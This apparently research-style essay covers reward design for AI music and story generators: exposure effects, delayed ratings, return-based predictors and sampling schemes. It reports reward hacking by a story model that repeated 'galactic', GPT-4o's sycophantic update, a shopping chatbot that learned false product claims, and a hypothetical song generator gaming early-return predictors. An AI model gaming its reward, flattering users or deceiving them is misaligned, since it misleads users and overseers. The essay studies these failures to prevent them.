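If a developer trains a music generator on ratings that listeners give as soon as a clip ends, the generator can score higher by repeating the hook, without making better music. When a clip plays the same four bars six times, some of the increase in liking from exposure happens before the listener rates the clip. This is an inference from listening experiments such as Szpunar and colleagues', which did not involve a generator.

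The second way is to imitate a style that the system itself has made familiar. There is better evidence for part of this route, that a familiar style can win votes from people and from models. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes a finding that human preference data favours familiar text, known as *typicality bias*. It also cites 2024 work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that language models used as judges prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

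It is an inference that a system's ratings may rise as listeners hear more of its output and its style becomes more familiar. Suppose liking for a style rises by 0.1 points each time the number of works people have heard in it doubles. A generator whose output grows from 5% to 20% of what people hear would then gain 0.2 points without any improvement in the works.

Only a service that controls what people see can use the third way, showing a work more often. If the reward is the average rating, regardless of how many plays came before it, extra plays just before the rating request will raise the reward. Rewarding the number of readers instead of ratings is even riskier, because promoting a work brings it more readers whether or not they like it.

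Some training data for story writing already uses reader counts. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) built a reward model from about 100,000 pairs of stories. In roughly 6,000 of them, both stories came from the Chinese site Douban, and the one with more readers was treated as better. Both stories in a pair shared a genre or an author's column, which removes some irrelevant differences, but one may still have been promoted more than the other. These pairs are a small part of the data, and the experiment did not measure how much promotion affected the model.

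### A story generator that exploited its reward

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short stories, using a reward model fitted to human preferences between stories. The reward kept rising over 200 training steps, but the score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

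This is a demonstrated case of *reward hacking*, in which training raises a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. It isn't an exposure effect, because the reward model scored each story separately and did not change as "galactic" spread, so the word's repetition across stories could not affect its scores. People who rate one story each wouldn't notice the repetition. Only someone who reads many of the stories would get tired of the theme, which is a reason to collect some ratings from regular users.

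Baldo and colleagues reduced the problem with penalties that changed during training. Every five steps, a second language model read 32 recent stories with their scores, looked for patterns the reward seemed to favour, and wrote a penalty for each new one. A third model then deducted 0.5 from the reward for each penalty a story triggered. With this correction, the final benchmark score was 60.5. But a model can spot an overused word more easily than it can predict which stories people will stop liking in a month.

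Recent work on rewards for creative writing has concentrated on improving judgments rather than collecting them after a delay. Neither Baldo and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues used delayed ratings. Xia and colleagues' best model picked the preferred story out of four 75.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the best existing model. But the test used either model votes that people checked or people's own rankings to decide which story was preferred. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a reward model that explains in words why one story is better, where earlier models gave only a score or a choice. An explanation gives the generator more guidance, but it doesn't show whether a reader would still agree with it after a month.

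### What short-term feedback did to a chatbot

The best-known failure of short-term feedback is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

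OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. OpenAI believed that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI followed the users' response and released it.

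The case shows that a large developer can include short-term approval in a reward, test the result on users' short-term approval, and miss the problem both times. It doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data, because the developer made several changes at once. Flattery also differs from inflation by exposure, because a user can enjoy it on first contact.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of chatbots trained to advise shoppers. One version learned from feedback given straight after the conversation, and the other from feedback given after a simulation had shown the outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution the shopper needed. A language model played the shopper during training. Liang and colleagues then tested both versions on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5, found out whether their purchase met their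 requirements, and rated the service again.

| Training feedback | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | Share who regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings. The first had learned to make false claims about products, which pleased people until they found out the claims were false.

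The result supports later feedback in general, but the method doesn't carry over easily to songs and stories. The second rating came after new information, not after weeks of waiting, and a song has no hidden specification to reveal. Liang and colleagues' argument also depends on keeping the simulated outcome independent of what the chatbot said, so that the chatbot gains nothing by distorting it. But a simulation of how much someone will like a song next month has to depend on the song itself. If the simulation overrates a certain kind of chorus, training can push the model to write more choruses of that kind.

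### What each signal can and can't show

A developer can choose from four main signals, but a system could raise any of them without making work that people value for longer.

| Signal | What it measures best | How a system could raise it cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| First-contact rating | Appeal before any contact with the work | Easy or familiar styles; a favourable place in the running order |
| Immediate rating after repetition | Liking during a burst of contact | Extra plays, repeated hooks, or a request timed before satiation |
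| Delayed rating on a fresh showing | Liking once short-lived effects have weakened | Reminders or similar works in the interval; a lasting lift that any work would get |
| Unprompted return | Willingness to spend more time on the work | Memorable titles, habit, unfinished stories |

First-contact ratings are the simplest to collect, and earlier exposure to the work can't inflate them. But they favour work that is easy to take in, which may be why readers preferred AI poems to poems by well-known poets. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found a strong recency bias when people judged text or audio in sequence, so a service should also randomise the order of clips.

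An immediate rating after repetition is the weakest basis for a reward. It reflects liking for the work, the temporary lift from repetition, and satiation, and the service can change how much each one counts by choosing when to ask. The rating is still useful as an early warning. If people are sick of a song after four plays, the developer may want to know that before putting it on a playlist.

The delayed rating is the closest measure of lasting appreciation, provided the service doesn't send the listener reminders about the song or fill the delay with similar ones. Either would renew the exposure whose effects the delay is meant to let fade.

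Unprompted return has the advantage that people have to spend time on it. But Manolovitz and Ogihara found that repeated songs were also easier to remember, so a reward for returns could favour a memorable title over a better song. It could also reward habit, since someone may put on the same album every morning without caring much about it. Returns can also miss appreciation, because a reader may consider a harrowing novel one of the best they have read and never open it again.

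### Can returns separate impulse from value?

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, proposed a way to estimate how much value people get from a platform by looking at when they come back. In their model, each visit raises the rate of later visits in two ways. An impulsive pull fades quickly, and a pull based on real usefulness fades slowly. The rate of visits at any moment is

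λ = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)],

where μ is the person's usual rate, the sum runs over past visits, and s is the time since each one. The α terms give the size of the two pulls and depend on what the person saw during the visit. The β terms give the speed at which the pulls fade.

In simulations, the impulsive pull decayed at a rate of β₁ = 4 and the useful pull at β₂ = 1. One unit of time after a visit, less than 2% of the impulsive pull remains, compared with 37% of the useful one. A burst of quick returns therefore suggests impulse, while later returns suggest value. With enough simulated visits, Agarwal and colleagues estimated both pulls accurately. When value and engagement conflicted, recommending items by estimated value gave much better results than recommending them by engagement.

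Like the simple test of immediate and delayed ratings, the method assumes that the unwanted influence fades first. When Agarwal and colleagues made both influences fade at the same rate, the estimates of what people valued became very inaccurate. Exposure could easily cause this failure, because if the lift from repeated plays lasts as long as appreciation does, the timing of returns can't separate the two. The model also leaves out long-term addiction, and all of the data were synthetic.

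Agarwal and colleagues warn against simply rewarding the number of daily users. A platform could raise that number by making each session so compelling that people return on impulse before the urge from the last session fades.

### A ranking that reverses after a month

The following invented ratings show how much the choice of signal can matter. Randomly chosen listeners rate two songs and a set of comparison works from 1 to 7. Some are hearing the works for the first time, some have just heard them four times, and some did so 30 days ago. First-time listeners' ratings stay the same over the month.

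| Work | First contact | Just after four exposures | 30 days later | 30-day gain | Gain net of comparison works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Comparison works | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

A reward based on immediate ratings would be 0.9 points higher for A than for B. People also rate A 0.3 points higher on first contact, but after 30 days they rate B 0.3 points higher. By then, B has gained half a point more than ordinary works given the same exposure, and A has gained slightly less than those works.

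Subtracting the comparison works' gain doesn't correct the immediate rating. Just after the exposures, the comparison works have gained 0.5, A has gained 0.8 and B has gained 0.2. A developer who made the subtraction on day 0 would get +0.3 for A and -0.3 for B, and would wrongly become even more confident that A is the better song.

### Why the reward shouldn't be the gain

Net gain favours B, but using it as the reward would ignore how much people like the work. Suppose a third song's rating rises from 2.0 at first contact to 3.4 after 30 days. Its net gain is 1.2, more than twice B's, although people rate it two points lower than B.

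A generator could also increase its reward by making first impressions worse. If a harsh opening lowered B's first-contact rating from 4.7 to 3.7 and left the 30-day rating at 5.4, the net gain would rise from 0.5 to 1.5, even though nobody would like the song any better and some new listeners would turn it off.

The opposite mistake is to treat all gain as inflation and penalise it. Let the reward be the 30-day rating minus k times the 30-day gain:

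A: 5.1 − 0.1k  
B: 5.4 − 0.7k

B gets the higher reward only while k is below 0.5. At k = 1 the penalty removes the whole gain, leaving only the first-contact rating, so A gets the higher reward again. Training a system on this reward would steer it away from work that takes getting used to, such as the demanding portraits that novices came to like after thinking about them.

A better reward keeps the later level of liking and removes only the lift that any work would get:

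reward = L(n, d) − C(n, d),

where L is the mean rating of the work after n exposures and a delay of d days, and C is the average gain of comparison works on the same schedule. For A this is 5.1 − 0.2 = 4.9, and for B it is 5.4 − 0.2 = 5.2. B keeps credit for the half point that ordinary works don't gain.

Subtracting C can change rankings only when a service has shown some works more than others. For example, an ordinary song that people heard four times one month ago scores 4.2, and a new song that nobody had heard before scores 4.1. After the correction, the first song drops to 4.0 and the new one moves ahead. The service then gains nothing, on average, by scheduling extra plays.

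### Predicting later interest from the first few days

Waiting a month for every reward would make training very slow, so the developer needs to predict the delayed rating. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) at Spotify tested a similar idea on podcasts. They predicted the number of days on which a listener would return to a show during the 59 days after first hearing it. They learned the usual pattern of returns from 200 shows released in late 2021 and tested the predictions on 200 others released in early 2022.

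The prediction starts from the average show and moves up or down as data arrive. In a version with a single early signal,

estimate = usual total + w × (early returns − usual early returns).

The weight w is larger when early returns have predicted later ones well and when more listeners have tried the show. Suppose shows usually get 3.4 return days in total and 1.2 in the first ten days, and a new show gets 1.6 in its first ten. If w is 2.4 with 100 listeners, the estimate is 3.4 + 2.4 × 0.4 = 4.36 days. If w is only 0.86 with ten listeners, the estimate is 3.74 days. The full method does this for every day at once and accounts for the higher chance that someone who returned on one day will return on another.

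About ten days of data explained more than half of the variance in an individual listener's total. For a show's average, eight days explained half of the variance and a month explained 95%. A cruder signal, whether people came back the day after discovering a show, worked about as well in simulations for the first month, but after that the system using it kept choosing inferior shows.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month test of the method on Spotify's real recommendations, involving hundreds of millions of users. The existing system learned only from listeners who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier. For recently released shows, adding the early data increased the number of days on which listeners later returned, per recommendation shown, by more than 50%. Across all shows, the increase was over 10%, but people tried slightly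 fewer new shows, so first-day figures alone would have made the new system look worse.

This is strong evidence that early behaviour can predict later behaviour on a large scale. But the later behaviour was habitual listening to podcasts, which keep releasing new episodes. Coming back for episode 12 is different from wanting to hear the same song again, and a daily news show has more chances to bring people back than a six-part documentary. The test also didn't measure gains from exposure, so some of the later listening may have come from exposure that would have helped any show.

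### A workable sampling scheme

A service could combine these ideas by training on predicted delayed ratings and checking the predictions on a small random sample.

The service would first need to log the date and length of every play for each listener and song, whether the listener chose it, and how many similar songs they heard around the same time. Without this record, the service can't distinguish a delayed rating given after one play from one given after 20.

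Since people replay songs they already like, the service should also randomise a small share of its recommendations, perhaps 2%. For each song in this share, it would offer some randomly chosen listeners four plays over a few days and keep the song out of other listeners' recommendations. Some listeners will skip the plays, but the analysis should still compare everyone who was offered them with everyone who wasn't, because including only the people who listened would let their existing preferences bias the result. Comparing the full groups measures the effect of offering four plays, which will be smaller than the effect of hearing them.

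Thirty days later, the service would play the song to a random sample from both groups and ask for a rating. Listeners to whom it had not played the song before would provide the first-contact rating for that date. Ordinary songs played on the same schedule would provide C. The service should also contact people who have stopped using it, because otherwise it would miss songs that helped drive them away.

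The last step is to train a model that predicts the delayed rating from what the service knows in the first few days. One early rating can't be enough. In the invented example, any formula that gives higher predictions to songs with higher immediate ratings will put A ahead of B. The model needs a second signal that behaves differently, such as early returns. Suppose data from older songs give

predicted 30-day rating = 2.9 + 0.4F + 3P,

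where F is the first-contact rating and P is the share of listeners who come back on their own within ten days. If 5% come back to A and 20% to B, the predictions are 5.05 and 5.38. The model now puts B first, 20 days before the delayed ratings arrive. Subtracting C gives the reward for training.

A generator produces far more songs than people can listen to, so a second model would have to estimate this reward from the audio alone. Training could exploit that model's errors too, so the service should check both models against new delayed ratings.

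### Cost, lag and a changing generator

Delayed ratings are expensive partly because individual ratings are inconsistent. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, the reliability of a single rater was 0.31 for audio and 0.24 for text, where 1 is perfect agreement. Moderate reliability took about three times as many ratings, and good reliability about nine times as many.

Nine delayed ratings for each of 1,000 songs comes to 9,000 ratings. If 60% of the people asked reply, the service has to make 15,000 requests, or 30,000 with the first-contact group. Nine ratings per song are too few to tell whether people prefer B to A. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, reliably detecting the 0.3-point difference between them takes about 390 ratings of each song. But the predictor is trained on all 1,000 songs together, so it is usually better to spread the ratings thinly over many songs than to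 measure a few precisely.

The delay is harder to solve by spending more money. If the developer updates the generator every week, four newer versions will be out before the first version's delayed ratings come in. Zhang and colleagues simulated a similar problem by replacing one podcast in the selection every day. They measured how much listening each system lost compared with always choosing the best show. A system that waited for the full 60-day outcome did no better than one that relied on next-day returns. A third system, which used early data as it arrived, lost less than half as much listening as either.

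That advantage depended on what the system had learned from earlier shows. When Zhang and colleagues removed this knowledge, the method did about as badly as waiting. A new generator could create a worse problem by leaving the system with knowledge that was no longer right. The generator would also be training against this predictor, whereas podcast makers were not training against Spotify's.

Suppose a new version learns to end songs just before the final chorus resolves, and 20% of listeners come back within ten days to hear the ending again. If the first-contact rating is 4.7, the formula still predicts a later rating of 5.38. But if listeners have tired of the trick after a month, the actual rating may be 4.6. Early returns predicted later liking for the older songs, but they no longer do because training has changed how the songs end.

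Retraining the predictor on new data will help, but may not be enough. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the faults they had discovered, and reward hacking still occurred. The service should therefore keep sampling delayed ratings for every new version and compare them with the predictions. It should also limit how far a new version may move from the last version with delayed ratings. If the average predicted rating rises from 5.0 to 5.4 between versions while the sampled 30-day rating stays at 5.0, only the predictions have improved, and the developer should return to the earlier version.
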